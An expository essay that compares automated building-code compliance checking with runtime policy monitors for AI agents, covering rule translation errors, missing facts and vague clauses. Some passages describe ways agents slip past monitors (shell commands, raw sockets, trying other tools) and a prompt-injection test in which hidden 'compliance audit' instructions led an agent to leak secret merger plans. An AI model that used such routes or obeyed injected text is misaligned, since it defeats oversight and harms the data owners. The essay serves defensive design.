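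**Lean** is a proof assistant, a program that checks mathematical proofs mechanically. Bhat, Ekbote and colleagues (2026), in *interwhen*, have a language model write a formal specification of each rule, then a checker, then a proof that the two always agree. One example is a rule for a retail agent that a refund must go to the original payment method or a gift card. For a refund *r*, the specification would be something like:

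valid(*r*) ⇔ target(*r*) = original method, or target(*r*) is a gift card.

The theorem is that the checker returns "true" for exactly the refunds that are valid in this sense. Lean rejects faulty proofs, so a person only has to review the specification, which is usually shorter and easier to read than the code.

But the theorem does not show that the specification matches the written policy. Elsewhere, Bhat and colleagues state the retail rule with one more word, saying that the refund may go to an *existing* gift card. If the specification follows the shorter wording, the checker will allow a refund to a newly issued card, and the proof will still be valid. Bhat and colleagues say that a person has to compare the specification with the text. On a set of telecom tasks, their Lean checkers did almost as well as Python checkers that people had validated by hand, so coding errors were probably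 not the main problem there.

### Translating the confirmation rule

The hospital policy's rule 5.1 shows how a translation can go wrong while every formal guarantee holds. It forbids writing to a patient's record without "explicit confirmation of the exact intended content". The following Datalog version stays close to that wording:

```
Deny(a)      :- Write(a), not Confirmed(a).
Confirmed(a) :- Content(a, c), Stated(m, c),
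                Confirms(u, m), Before(u, a).
```

A write counts as confirmed if the agent stated the write's content in a message and the user's reply confirmed that message before the write. This definition settles both questions about the rule from the background section. If the agent corrects a dose after the doctor's "yes", the content no longer matches what the doctor confirmed, and the checker blocks the write. If the agent lists three changes in one message, a single "yes" confirms all three. A hospital might want a stricter rule for the second case, but it can see what the translator chose.

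The Cedar version is different. Slightly simplified, it is:

```
forbid (principal, action, resource)
when { context.tool is a write tool &&
       !(context.session.pending_write_confirmed == true) };
```

Cedar doesn't store earlier calls, so a separate program reads the trace and sets the flag `pending_write_confirmed` to true if the agent has restated the patient's record number and date of birth and the user's latest message is a confirmation. The program doesn't check the content of the write. An agent could restate these details correctly, get a "yes" from the doctor and then order ten times the intended dose, and rule 5.1 would allow it.

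Rule 5.1 also fired exactly as often as rule 2.4, which is about restating the patient's identity, because the two rules cover the same tools and test the same flag. The translation reduces two separate safeguards in the policy to a single check, which is closer to rule 2.4.

Cedar enforces its version of rule 5.1 perfectly. A proof in Lean wouldn't reveal the mistake either if the specification defined "confirmed" by the same flag. To find it, someone has to read the flag's definition alongside the policy.

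### Common translation errors and how to find them

Four kinds of error keep recurring in translations of building codes and agents' policies. The handrail check could suffer from all of them:

| Error | What it would do to the handrail check | How to find it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lost cross-reference | The exemption is there but the duty is missing, so nothing fails | Trace each clause to its rules |
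| Invented condition | The duty only applies to staircases over 1 m wide, a limit that is not in the text | Trace each rule back to its clause |
| Dropped exception | A staircase with four risers fails | Search for contradictions, then try test cases |
| Wrong scope | The height rule no longer covers handrails on short staircases | Translate the rule back into prose, then try test cases |

**Clause-to-rule tracing** works in both directions. Palumbo and colleagues check that at least one formal rule represents each relevant requirement, which reveals omissions if the reviewer also follows every cross-reference. They also check that the text justifies each formal rule, which reveals invented rules.

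Mondl and colleagues label each Cedar rule with the part of the policy it came from. This makes the rules easy to trace, but a reviewer who checks only that a rule has a label won't notice decisions that were added in translation. For example, Rule 3.4 of the policy requires the agent to retrieve only what it needs. The Cedar version blocks any query for more than 50 records, and it fired 139 times. The policy doesn't include that number. According to a comment in the code, legitimate queries in the recorded runs were typically for ten records or fewer, so 50 left plenty of room. That may be a sensible limit, but the hospital should set it.

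**Contradiction search** looks for pairs of rules that give incompatible verdicts. It finds a dropped exception if the translator encoded the exception separately, as with the handrail permission that a denial overrides. It can't find an exception that nobody encoded. For example, the hospital policy lets the agent mark an order as urgent if the user asks. An early Cedar rule blocked urgent orders even when the user had asked for them, and Mondl and colleagues later replaced it. Contradiction search would miss this error because it compares formal rules only with one another, not with the policy document.

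They left out another exception knowingly. When an order looks like a duplicate, the policy requires the agent to ask whether the user wants a new entry. The Cedar rule forbids all duplicates, because the recorded conversations contained nothing to show the user's answer.

**Back-translation** means turning the formal rule back into ordinary language and comparing the result with the original. Hjelseth and Nisbet tried this on a Dubai regulation that allows some service rooms, such as guard rooms, to be smaller than other rooms if they have a floor area of at least 6.5 m² and a shortest side of at least 2.1 m. In their back-translation, a room meets the exception by being a service room "or" by having those dimensions, so, taken literally, a 2 m² guard room would comply. They describe the result as correct, although they shortened the text for publication, so the mistake may not have been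 in the logic. Back-translation catches errors only if somebody reads the output sceptically. If a language model does the translating, it should see only the formal rule. Otherwise it may repeat the original sentence and hide the error.

Software can detect some scope errors without anyone reading the rule. One of Wu and colleagues' rules was missing the condition that links a space to the exits provided for it. The rule was grammatically correct but would have applied to every exit in the building. Their software draws each condition as a point and connects two points if the conditions share a variable. Because the condition was missing, the drawing split into separate pieces, so the software could warn that part of the rule no longer limited the rest. This check is useful and easy to run, but it would not catch a wrong number in a rule.

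Test cases are examples for which someone who knows the rule has already decided the right verdict. The best ones are close to the rule's limits. Hjelseth and Nisbet's table for the Norwegian standard lists a "minimum of 1,8 m" as "more than" 1.8 m. This may only be loose notation, but a test with a route exactly 1.8 m wide would show whether the check wrongly rejects it. For the handrail clause, the obvious test cases are staircases with five and six risers.

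Past disputes are another good source of test cases. In *Appeal Board Decision #1239*, British Columbia's Building Code Appeal Board considered steps with five risers in total and a landing at ground level. The local official counted them as one stair and wanted a handrail. The Board decided that they were two stairs, neither with more than three risers, so no handrail was required. A checker for that code should give the same answer, which it will do only if the translator has defined "stair" with such landings in mind.

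A set of test cases also needs plenty of examples that should pass. When Mondl and colleagues replayed the benchmark's original, non-adversarial tasks, their rules blocked 253 of the 259 runs in which the agent tried to write to a record. They present the high rate as a sign of broad coverage, but it could equally mean that the rules are too strict, because a rule banning all writes would have blocked all 259.

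All four checks rely on the written policy being correct, which it sometimes isn't. Bhat and colleagues found that a telecom policy allowed an agent to add at most 2 GB of data to a customer's plan, while the benchmark expected exactly 2 GB. They found such gaps by running the agent on ten training tasks and reading the traces. Each time, they corrected the policy text and regenerated the checker instead of editing the code directly. Like Hjelseth and Nisbet's redrafting, this keeps the decision in the document that the rule's owner can read.

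## Supplying the facts that the checks need

A correctly translated rule still gives no useful verdict if the building model lacks the facts the rule depends on. The handrail check from the last section passes a staircase if it has at most five risers, or if it has a handrail or a guide, so the program needs the number of risers and a record of any handrails and guides. AECbytes' *CORENET e-PlanCheck*, an article about Singapore's IFC-based checking system, gives the handrail exemption as an example of a simple clause that is hard to implement. Building models usually store a staircase as a single volume, so the checker has to work out from the shape how many risers there are, where the landing is and whether there is a handrail.

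According to AECbytes, Singapore's code required an exit corridor to have a clear width of 1.5 m, walls and doors with a fire rating of at least one hour, and a connection to an exit door leading to a safe space outside. A program can measure the width of any corridor, but it can't determine whether the 1.5 m requirement applies if nothing in the model marks the corridor as an exit route. If no corridors are marked, a check that looks only at marked exit corridors will report no failures, just as it would for a building that complies.

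There are three ways to fill such gaps, and they put the work on different people.

### Requiring the designer to supply the data

The simplest remedy is to make the designer enter every fact the rules need. Singapore does this in CORENET X, an online system for building approvals that it is introducing in phases. Designers submit their models in IFC+SG, a version of IFC with extra properties for Singapore's regulations.

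The code of practice for CORENET X (2025) accepts a tree drawn as a "lollipop object" if the model includes its girth, height and status. CORENET X's *IFC+SG Resource Toolkit* lets a designer draw a ramp with the software's floor tool if the exported file labels it correctly. This saves a lot of unnecessary drawing, but the check then relies on what the designer declared, so if someone enters the wrong girth for a tree, the drawing won't reveal the error.

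Entering data by hand also creates errors. CORENET X's *Essential Points for Model Quality* lists missing components, wrong object types and incomplete properties as frequent causes of failed checks and delays. A designer who types "IfcTanl" instead of "IfcTank" loses the data, because the software doesn't export it. A building that complies with the code can therefore fail the check. Checking functions written by language models can similarly fail when a building model uses unfamiliar property names.

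Designers can find such gaps before they submit by using an Information Delivery Specification (IDS), a machine-readable list of required data in a standard format from buildingSMART, the organisation behind IFC. Each entry identifies a group of objects and the information they must carry, such as the number of risers for every staircase. The format covers the alphanumeric information in a model and leaves geometry to another standard (van Berlo and Fischer, 2023, *IDS*). An IDS check would therefore accept a staircase modelled with 12 risers but a declared count of 4. Loibl (2024) used IDS to specify the information that an escape-route analysis needs. That seems sensible, since the specification lists what designers must enter and other software can do the analysis.

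### Deriving facts from the model

A developer can instead write software that works out the missing facts. Writing it takes more skill than filling in a form, but the developer only does it once for each kind of fact, while designers have to enter data for every project.

Singapore's earlier system used FORNAX, a platform from the local company novaCITYNETS. FORNAX converts the basic objects in an IFC file into richer ones that include the calculations needed to check a building code. In IFC, for example, an apartment is just a collection of spaces. The corresponding FORNAX object can list those spaces, find the apartment's exit door and calculate areas, volumes and walking distances.

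One rule limited the travel distance from any point in an apartment to the nearest exit to 20 m. A program can't test every point, so FORNAX tested one point in each room:

1. List all the spaces in the apartment.
2. For each space, find the point farthest from its door or doors.
3. Find the apartment's main exit door.
4. Calculate the walking distance from the point to that door.
5. Compare the distance with 20 m.

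If the far corner of a bedroom is 7 m from the bedroom door and the door is 11 m from the exit, the total is 18 m and the bedroom passes. A study with distances of 6 m and 15 m fails because its total is 21 m.

Testing one point is enough for a room with one door, because everybody in the room has to leave through that door. With two doors, this method can miss the worst point. For example, a narrow room might be 8 m long with a door at each end, where the exit is 5 m beyond door A and the shortest way there from door B is back through the room. The point farthest from both doors is in the middle, 9 m from the exit, but somebody at door B is 13 m from the exit. A program that followed the five steps literally would need an extra step for such rooms.

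Derived facts also depend on the facts already in the model. If the designer forgot to assign a room to the apartment, the program never measures that room. Designers using FORNAX therefore still had some work to do, and the system included a tool for adding information to the IFC file before the check.

Some checks need a chain of derived facts. *Automating Geometry-Intensive Compliance Checking in BIM* (Xiao, Koh and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of checking the number and width of exit doors. The program has to find out what the building is for, look up the floor area per person for that use, and combine this with the room sizes to get the number of occupants. With made-up figures, a 300 m² room at 1.5 m² per person holds 200 people. If someone has wrongly labelled the building as offices, at 10 m² per person, the program counts only 30. The building may then end up with too few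 exits, even though all the arithmetic after the wrong label is correct.

Xiao and colleagues say that checkers based on fixed templates can't follow such a chain, so a user has to calculate the number of occupants and enter it by hand. Their own system uses language models to connect the question, the code and the building model. It correctly answered 84.3% of 679 questions about fire safety codes. That is useful for a designer who wants a quick answer, but about one answer in six was wrong.

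### Inferring facts with machine learning

Bloch (2022), in *Connecting research on semantic enrichment of BIM*, reports that even users of Solibri had to specify by hand what each room was for, how many exits the building had and where the fire compartments were. Researchers have managed to infer much of this automatically. Some used if-then rules written by experts, while others trained a program on labelled examples. The results depended heavily on what the software had to recognise:

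| What the software classified | Method | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Parts of a concrete bridge, in one synthetic model | Rules | 100% |
| Building elements of five types | Rules | 100% |
| Mechanical, electrical and plumbing objects, in 32 building graphs | Rules | At least 90% |
| Rooms in apartments | Machine learning | 82% |

The figure for mechanical, electrical and plumbing objects comes from *MEP domain object classification through interdomain rule-based semantic enrichment on knowledge graphs* (Utkucu and Sacks, 2023), and the other three come from Bloch's review. Rules work well when objects have distinctive shapes, as the parts of a bridge do. Utkucu and Sacks traced their errors to objects whose shapes and connections were not distinctive enough. Rooms are even harder to classify, because a bedroom and a study can have the same shape. In *Comparing machine learning and rule-based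 inferencing for semantic enrichment of BIM models*, Bloch and Sacks (2018) tried rules and machine learning on rooms in apartments, and found that machine learning worked but rules were unsuitable.

If a check needs every room in a six-room apartment labelled correctly, an accuracy of 82% per room would give it correct labels for only about 30% of apartments (0.82⁶), assuming errors are independent. Errors probably cluster in unusual apartments, so the real share may be higher. The result also came from a very small set of training examples, and a current model would probably do better.

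The two methods also fail differently. If the rules and the data are correct, the conclusions drawn from them are correct too, and an expert can check the rules by reading them. A trained classifier gives only a probable answer. It shifts the work to the people who label the training examples, and someone still has to review the doubtful cases.

Machine learning may be most useful for checking what designers declare. Bloch describes studies that trained software to find mislabeled objects, such as a steel bearing plate exported as a beam. If the software makes a mistake in this role, somebody only has to take a second look, whereas an error in a label that the checker relies on can change the result.

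### What a checker can find out about an agent's action

Tool schemas, data-origin labels and stored state supply an agent's checker with the kind of facts that an enriched building model supplies to a building-code checker. A tool schema defines the name and type of each argument, which makes an action readable to the checker, as object types do for a building. Data-origin labels record where each piece of information came from. Stored state covers everything the checker can look up, such as bookings, approvals and user roles. The tool developers and the company that runs the agent have to provide all three.

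Even so, not every fact that a rule needs is equally reliable:

| Kind of fact | Example | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Observed | The recipient and amount of a payment | The arguments of the tool call |
| Derived | Whether the agent opened this patient's record before writing to it | The trace and stored state |
| Asserted | Why the agent wants the record | The agent's own statement |

Observed facts are more reliable for agents than for buildings. A building model describes what someone intends to build, and the builder may do something else. The arguments of a tool call determine what the tool does, so a payment call with an amount of $500 will pay $500.

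A tool call's arguments can also include claims made by the agent. If a tool for opening medical records has a field called "reason", the checker can read what the agent wrote there but can't verify it. The same problem could affect the airline tool that Hong and colleagues changed to also take the user's number. If the agent fills in that number, a match with the ticket shows only that the agent named the right owner, so the number should come from the login session.

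FORGE, the monitor built by Palumbo and colleagues, derives facts from a graph of which messages and tool results may have influenced each later event. If an agent reads an untrusted document and then a confidential file, any email it writes afterwards inherits both labels, and a rule can stop that email from leaving the company. Palumbo and colleagues designed the graph to include too many connections rather than too few, because a missing connection would hide a possible leak. The extra connections may block some harmless actions.

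More precise labels let more legitimate work through. Palumbo and colleagues compared two policies on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers hide instructions in the data that an agent reads. One policy blocked every consequential action once anything untrusted had entered the agent's context. The other looked at the individual action, including whether the user had asked for its effect and where its target came from. All three configurations below also repeated the user's request to the agent as a basic defence:

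| Policy | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No enforcement | 14.1% | 83.7% |
| Labels on the whole context | 0.6% | 33.2% |
| Rules about each action and its target | 0.9% | 62.5% |

With the more detailed facts, the agent regained over half of the lost tasks with almost no loss of security. But somebody had to write rules for individual actions and arguments, and the agent still completed about a quarter fewer tasks than it did without enforcement.

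Other facts come from conversation. Palumbo and colleagues wrote rules for an airline agent that extract the reason for a cancellation from the customer's messages. Their rules for a retail agent take the original payment method from the store's records, which is safer because the customer can't change it by rephrasing a message. Where a rule has to interpret language, the developer can plug in a trained classifier, which brings back the problem of the 82%. FORGE's rules work only with true and false, so a classifier's 60% probability of a confirmation has to be converted to one or the other. Palumbo and colleagues suggest extending the rule language so that the uncertainty carries through to the final decision.

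### Why shell commands resist enrichment

A tool such as `send_email(to, body)` is fairly easy to check because the recipient has its own field. Many agents can also run shell commands, which are text instructions to the operating system. A shell command puts the whole action in one string, much like a building model that stores a staircase as a single volume.

Some commands are still easy to read. `rm report.txt` deletes one named file. `rm -r "$DIR"` deletes whichever folder `DIR` names when the command runs. `python cleanup.py` could delete files, send them to someone, or both, depending on a script that the agent may have written a minute earlier. Better parsing helps only up to a point, because no program can work out what every possible script will do.

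The remedies resemble those for buildings. A company can require better data by replacing the shell with narrow tools such as `delete_file(path)`, but the agent can then do only what those tools allow. Or the company can run the command in an isolated environment and record which files it changes and which connections it tries to open. This record is reliable, but it often lacks the facts the rule depends on. For example, it may show that the command tried to send 40 kilobytes to some address, but not whether those bytes were a patient's file.

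Free-form actions can also make a monitor's information about other actions unreliable. In one of its trials, FORGE stopped a coding agent from publishing code until security scans had covered every recent edit. A monitor can apply that rule only if it has a complete list of edits. If it records only edits made with the editing tool, and the agent changes a file through the shell, the last scan will look up to date when it isn't. According to Palumbo and colleagues, FORGE intercepts tool calls and requests made through common web libraries, but a program that writes directly to a network socket bypasses it.

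### When a fact is still missing

Some facts will be missing however much work people put in. The handrail check then needs a third verdict, "unknown", for cases where the missing fact could change the result:

| | 5 risers or fewer | More than 5 risers | Riser count unknown |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Has a handrail or guide | pass | pass | pass |
| Has neither | pass | fail | unknown |
| Not recorded | pass | unknown | unknown |

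A staircase with a handrail passes no matter how many risers it has, so the checker doesn't need to ask the designer for the number. The checker should request a missing fact only when it can't reach a verdict without it, which can save people a lot of data entry.

Many rule languages have no third value for unknown facts. Datalog, the language of FORGE's policies, treats any fact that it can't find or derive as false. The Datalog handrail rule from the last section denies a staircase that has more than five risers, no handrail and no guide. If the riser count is missing, the first condition fails and the rule doesn't deny the staircase, which then passes if the default is to allow. If the count is 12 but nobody recorded whether there is a handrail or guide, Datalog treats both as absent and the rule denies the staircase. The rule's author may not have intended either result.

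The examples in Palumbo and colleagues' paper show the same pattern. A missing approval blocks a call to a protected service, because the rule denies calls without one. A missing "untrusted" label lets an email out, because the rule denies only emails that have it. Authors of such policies should go through each condition and ask what happens if the fact is absent. They can also add a rule for the gap:

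```
CountKnown(s) :- Risers(s, n).
Ask(s) :- Staircase(s), not CountKnown(s),
          not Handrail(s), not Guide(s).
```

This catches a missing riser count. It catches a missing handrail record only if the model represents "no handrail" differently from "nobody entered anything".

Singapore's new checker reports missing data separately from violations. According to CORENET X's *Model Checker*, a quality check reports missing mandatory properties, and the regulatory check runs only where the necessary information is present. The designer can then fill the gaps before submitting. When data is missing, an agent's checker usually has to decide at once whether to block the action, let it pass or ask someone.

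The best choice depends on the costs. Let *p* be the probability that an action with a missing fact breaks the rule, *H* the harm if it does, *B* the cost of blocking a legitimate action and *Q* the cost of asking. The expected costs are

- *pH* for passing,
- (1 − *p*)*B* for blocking,
- *Q* for asking.

Suppose one such action in 100 breaks the rule, blocking a legitimate action costs $20 and asking costs $5. For a drug order where a violation does $100,000 of harm, passing costs $1,000 on average and blocking costs $19.80, so the checker should ask. For a formatting rule where a violation costs $10, passing is best because it costs 10 cents on average. Blocking is best for the drug order if nobody is available to answer and waiting is expensive.

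But *p* can change in response to the checker's behaviour. If the checker passes cases with missing facts, leaving out a fact becomes a way around the rule. A designer could avoid the handrail check by not entering the riser count, and a blocked agent may try another tool whose calls don't contain the fact. Where a violation could do serious harm, the checker shouldn't pass unknown cases, even if violations have been rare so far.

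The checker can often get a missing fact without interrupting a person, for instance by reading the patient's allergies from the hospital's records. It can also block the call and tell the agent what is missing. Palumbo and colleagues tested this on a group of agents that search US drug labels for evidence of side effects and need a supervisor's approval in each session. Without enforcement, the agents made 40 unapproved queries in 15 runs. With FORGE switched on, blocked agents requested approval and tried again. All 15 runs still reached the right answer, and the average run took 67 seconds instead of 59. The delay was small, but the approval step only protects anything if the supervisor would refuse a bad request.

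### Who answers for the data

Building checkers can rely on declared data partly because a named person is responsible for it. A submission to CORENET X includes the name and professional registration number of a "qualified person", who must review any problems the automatic check finds and confirm that the design complies. An inspector can later count the risers, and if the declared number is wrong, the authority knows whom to ask. The industry seems to want to keep such a role. *Object-centred automated compliance checking* (Doukari, Greenwood and colleagues, 2022) cites a survey in which industry partners favoured automated checking but insisted that a qualified human supervise the whole process.

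An agent has no registration to lose, and although the company that runs it may be responsible for what it does, usually nobody there has seen the particular statement a check relies on. There is also no good equivalent of an inspector's visit, since there may be nothing to inspect that would show why an agent opened a record.

Attackers can also influence what an agent asserts. In one of Palumbo and colleagues' tests, an agent had to summarise a document from outside the company and email the summary. Hidden instructions in the document presented sending out secret files as part of a mandatory compliance audit. The agent had been told not to leak data, but it sent secret merger plans to the attacker in all five trials. If a checker had asked the agent for its purpose, the agent would probably have answered "a compliance audit". Policies based on security clearances and data-origin labels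 stopped the leak every time. Five trials with a small model, GPT-4.1-mini, are not much evidence of how often current agents are deceived this way. But an agent that is deceived will also misstate its purpose, so asking for the purpose adds little protection.

A checker should therefore not allow an otherwise forbidden action just because the agent gives a good reason. It should usually look for a fact from another source that serves the same purpose. FORGE does this for identity by verifying a certificate, token or key instead of trusting the name that the agent's software supplies. A hospital that allows access to records only for treatment could check whether the patient has an appointment with the doctor who is using the agent. The agent's own statement can still be a reason to block access, for example if it says it wants the record for marketing. Where no independent record exists,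 as with an emergency patient who has no appointment, the doctor should confirm the purpose and take responsibility for it.

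## Handling clauses that call for judgement

Some clauses can't be decided by an automated checker even when it has every relevant fact. Dimyadi and colleagues found that New Zealand's Acceptable Solutions sometimes state a minimum and then add "where practicable". Even a building model accurate to the centimetre can't settle whether a ramp was practicable on a steep site. Regulators around the world have the same problem. In interviews for *The Challenge of Automated Compliance Checking* (Fuchs, Fauth and colleagues, 2025), regulators and technical experts named ambiguous terminology as a key challenge, along with balancing human oversight and decisions by software.

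Agents' policies contain such clauses too. Suppose a hospital lets its agent "access only the records reasonably needed" for a task. A surgeon asks the agent to prepare notes for a knee operation, and the agent tries to open:

- the patient's current medications and allergies
- psychiatric notes on the patient from 15 years ago
- the record of the patient's sister, who once reacted badly to an anaesthetic
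- the records of 40 other patients who had the same operation

Most people would allow the medication list and refuse the 40 strangers. The old psychiatric notes are probably irrelevant, but a cautious anaesthetist might want them. The sister hasn't agreed to anything, yet some dangerous reactions to anaesthetics run in families.

### Open texture, ambiguity, vagueness and missing detail

The philosopher Friedrich Waismann introduced the term "open texture" in 1945. He imagined a creature that looks and behaves like a cat but then grows to a gigantic size. Nobody can say whether it is a cat, because people have never had to decide such a case. Waismann thought almost any term for things in the world is open in this way, however carefully people define it.

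H. L. A. Hart brought the idea into law, most fully in *The Concept of Law* (1961). A rule that bans vehicles from a park clearly covers an ordinary car, but may or may not cover a child's electric toy car. Hart gave two reasons why better drafting can't prevent such cases: rule-makers can't foresee every combination of facts, and so they haven't decided what they would want in the ones they didn't foresee. When a child brings a toy car to the park, somebody has to weigh the child's fun against the quiet of the park for the first time.

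An open-textured clause, in Hart's sense, has clear cases but no fixed boundary. Three other defects (ambiguity, vagueness and missing detail) look similar but need different remedies. Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026) distinguish the first two in *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*. "Harmful" is ambiguous because it has several meanings, such as physical, emotional or reputational harm. "Tall" is vague because it has one meaning, but no particular height makes a person tall. Zhang and Ma quote a sentence from hospital guidance that lacks detail. "Additional space may be required for special baths" doesn't specify how much space or which baths.

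The records clause could suffer from all of these:

| Problem | In the records clause | Remedy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ambiguity | A "record" could be a patient's whole file or one entry in it | Choose a meaning |
| Vagueness | Need is a matter of degree | Draw a line somewhere |
| Missing detail | The policy doesn't say whether the task is the surgeon's request or the patient's whole treatment | Ask the policy's owner |
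| Open texture | Nobody thought about relatives' records | Decide when the case arises |

Waismann held that more precise rules can remove vagueness but not open texture. A hospital that had fixed the first three problems could still have failed to foresee the sister's record.

It is possible to estimate how much judgement a clause leaves open by asking people to apply it. Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026), in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, give a set of raters a set of concrete cases. If a share *x* of the raters thinks the clause permits a case, the disagreement on that case is

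*d* = 4*x*(1 − *x*),

which is 0 when everybody agrees and 1 when the raters split evenly. (Each rater also answers whether the clause prohibits the case, and someone who can't say either way counts as half a vote.) The clause's score is the average over all the cases. Suppose that all of ten raters would let the agent read the medication list, five would allow the psychiatric notes, two the sister's record and none the 40 strangers. The four disagreements are 0, 1, 0.64 and 0, so the clause scores 0.41. The number only means something in comparison with another clause scored on the same cases by the same raters.

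Dong and colleagues tried this on 20 versions of a university speech policy, with 20 real campus controversies as cases and 30 people rating each version. They then replaced the people with language models playing different stakeholders. The two rankings of the policies had a moderate correlation of 0.48. Asking a model directly how ambiguous each policy was worked much less well. On a set of policies designed to sound clearer or vaguer than they were, the direct ratings nearly reversed the intended order. To find the vague clauses in an agent's policy, it is therefore better to collect verdicts on cases, preferably from people, than to ask a model which clauses look vague.

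### Ambiguity that regulators intend

*Unpacking Ambiguity in Building Requirements to Support Automated Compliance Checking* sorts the ambiguous clauses in English hospital-building guidance by where the ambiguity comes from. Regulators intended some of it, and the rest comes from the use of language, tacit knowledge or the needs of automation.

Clauses discussed earlier fit the three unintentional kinds. Singapore's handrail limit is a problem of language because it could apply to a flight or to a whole staircase. It is also partly a problem of tacit knowledge, meaning things that practitioners know but nobody has written down, because an experienced local reviewer probably knows which reading the authority uses. The third kind comes from automation. Anyone looking at the plan may see two rooms as "adjacent", but a program needs a rule for whether rooms that share only a corner count.

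Unintentional ambiguity seems to be the more common kind. *Automated Regulatory Compliance towards Quality Assurance in Healthcare Building Projects* (Soliman-Junior, Tzortzopoulos and Kagioglou, 2022) classified 468 requirements in a draft revision of the English guidance on primary and community care. It found 10.3% "naturally" subjective, because their subject is abstract, and 35.5% "artificially" subjective, because of poor sentence structure, undefined terms or overgeneralisation. If redrafting could make all the artificially subjective requirements objective, the objective share would rise from 54% to about 90%. That figure is an upper limit and comes from a single draft. Artificial subjectivity also doesn't match unintentional ambiguity exactly, because a regulator may deliberately leave open a clause that a careful editor could have made precise.

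Software can help find ambiguous sentences, but it can't sort the intended ambiguity from the unintended. Zhang and Ma trained several classifiers on their hand-labelled sentences. The one that missed the fewest found 99% of the ambiguous sentences, and 71% of the sentences it flagged were ambiguous. At those rates it would flag about 70% of all sentences, so a person would still have to read most of the document. The labels also don't show which ambiguity the regulator intended.

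The two kinds need opposite treatment because fixing a badly built sentence brings the rule closer to what the regulator meant, while removing intended openness changes which buildings comply. Zhang and Ma describe a method by Hjelseth that replaces phrases such as "well illuminated" with a minimum light level in lux. If the minimum for a hospital corridor were 200 lux, a corridor would fail if staff dimmed it to 150 lux at night so that patients could sleep, although an inspector might have called it well lit for its purpose. A corridor at 300 lux would pass even if its lamps dazzled elderly patients.

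Replacing "well illuminated" with a 200 lux limit also changes who decides. The judgement no longer falls to an official who knows the building, because whoever picked the number has already made it without seeing any building. That may be an improvement, since designers can then predict the outcome, but the regulator should choose whether to make the change. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) points out that American agencies routinely turn vague statutes into precise regulations through a public rulemaking process that leaves a record. A programmer who types 200 into a checker makes the same kind of decision without a public process or a record.

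Regulators may want openness because it lets a rule cover new technology and lets officials treat unlike cases differently. Dong and colleagues examined another possible reason, the common assumption that vague wording helps opponents agree on a text. In four public online discussions, one about ride-hailing in Taiwan and three about climate policy in Austria, more ambiguous statements did not win more support across opposing groups. In a separate British experiment, ambiguity mostly turned strong agreement into weak agreement. These results come from members of the public voting on short statements, not legislators bargaining over a bill, so they don't refute the assumption about laws. But they suggest that a company shouldn't keep a clause vague just to please everyone who has to approve the policy.

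### How performance-based codes cope

A performance-based code such as New Zealand's deliberately leaves designers some choice in how to comply, and sets a procedure for using it. A designer who doesn't want to follow an Acceptable Solution can propose an Alternative Solution. According to *Automated Building Code Compliance Checking*, the designer must then prove that it achieves the required result, usually with calculations or simulations and a review by outside experts.

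The Acceptable Solution works as a safe harbour, a set of actions that the rule's owner promises to treat as compliant. Most designers presumably follow it because they want that certainty. The designer of an unusual building can depart from it and argue that the design still complies. The open clause never needs an exact boundary, because it only has to be interpreted when somebody departs from the specification.

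This structure limits what a checker can conclude. If *A*(*d*) means that design *d* follows the Acceptable Solution and *C*(*d*) that it complies with the code, then

*A*(*d*) → *C*(*d*), but it doesn't follow that not *A*(*d*) → not *C*(*d*).

In Singapore, the listed staircase width is at least 1,000 mm. If a checker finds a 950 mm staircase, the design is outside the safe harbour, but the staircase may still be safe, so the right verdict is "needs review". A checker that reports "fail" treats an optional way to comply as a requirement, an error much like that of the translator who reversed the handrail exemption.

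Safe harbours don't eliminate judgement. The Acceptable Solutions contain "where practicable" clauses, so some designs that follow them still need a human decision. The other route is slow and expensive. That is tolerable for a building that will stand for decades, but an agent can't commission a simulation and an external review to open a record.

### Four treatments for the records clause

The hospital has four main options for its clause: a measurable substitute, a safe harbour with review of everything else, a language model as judge, or a person. They would treat the agent's four requests differently:

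| Request | Limit of 50 records per query | Safe harbour plus review | Language model as judge | Person |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Medications and allergies | allow | allow | allow | allow |
| Old psychiatric notes | allow | review | depends on the model and the wording | decides |
| Sister's record | allow | review | depends on the model and the wording | decides |
| 40 other patients | allow | review | probably block | refuse |

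**A measurable substitute** takes the least effort. The limit of 50 comes from Mondl and colleagues' Cedar translation of a similar clause. It gives an instant, predictable answer, and it would score 0 on Dong and colleagues' measure because no two raters would disagree about whether 40 is below 50. But it lets the agent read the files of 40 strangers, so agreement about what a rule permits doesn't show that the rule permits the right things.

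The hospital could choose a better substitute, such as the appointment check suggested earlier. That check blocks access to the 40 strangers' records, but it also blocks access to the sister's record and still allows access to the psychiatric notes. Any substitute based on one or two facts will get some cases wrong, so the hospital should choose one whose mistakes it can accept.

Even a numeric rule can be open to interpretation. *ARCHER* (2026) discusses a rule that a parking bay must be 2.4 m wide and 4.8 m long. A designer may have modelled the bay as a solid, as painted lines or as an object with typed-in dimensions, and reasonable ways of measuring these can give different answers about whether the bay complies. The limit of 50 records is also ambiguous. If it applies to each query, an agent can read 100 records in two queries, but if it applies to each task, somebody has to define where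 a task ends.

A substitute may be failing if requests cluster just below the limit, or if people keep complaining about blocked requests that were obviously fine. The formal rule can also show a problem before anyone uses it. *Executable Governance for AI* (2025), which uses language models to turn policies into rules, reports that the process sometimes drops qualifiers and blurs the difference between "may", "should" and "shall". If "reasonably" has disappeared from the formal rule, the owner should ask what replaced it.

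**A safe harbour plus review** follows New Zealand's arrangement. The hospital lists what the agent may always read when it prepares for an operation, such as the patient's medications, allergies, earlier operations and recent test results. Every other request goes to review. With 1,000 requests a day and 30 seconds per review, reviewing them all would take more than eight hours. If the list covers 90% of requests, reviewing the rest takes 50 minutes.

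The drawback is that the hospital has to write a list for each kind of task. A single list for all tasks would let an agent read someone's allergies in order to book them a parking space, which the original clause forbids. The hospital can use the review decisions to check whether a list is right. If reviewers approve nearly every request of a certain type, the list is too narrow and the hospital should add that type. If reviewers start rejecting requests merely because they are not on the list, they are treating the list as the whole rule, and the hospital has lost the flexibility it wanted from the word "reasonably".

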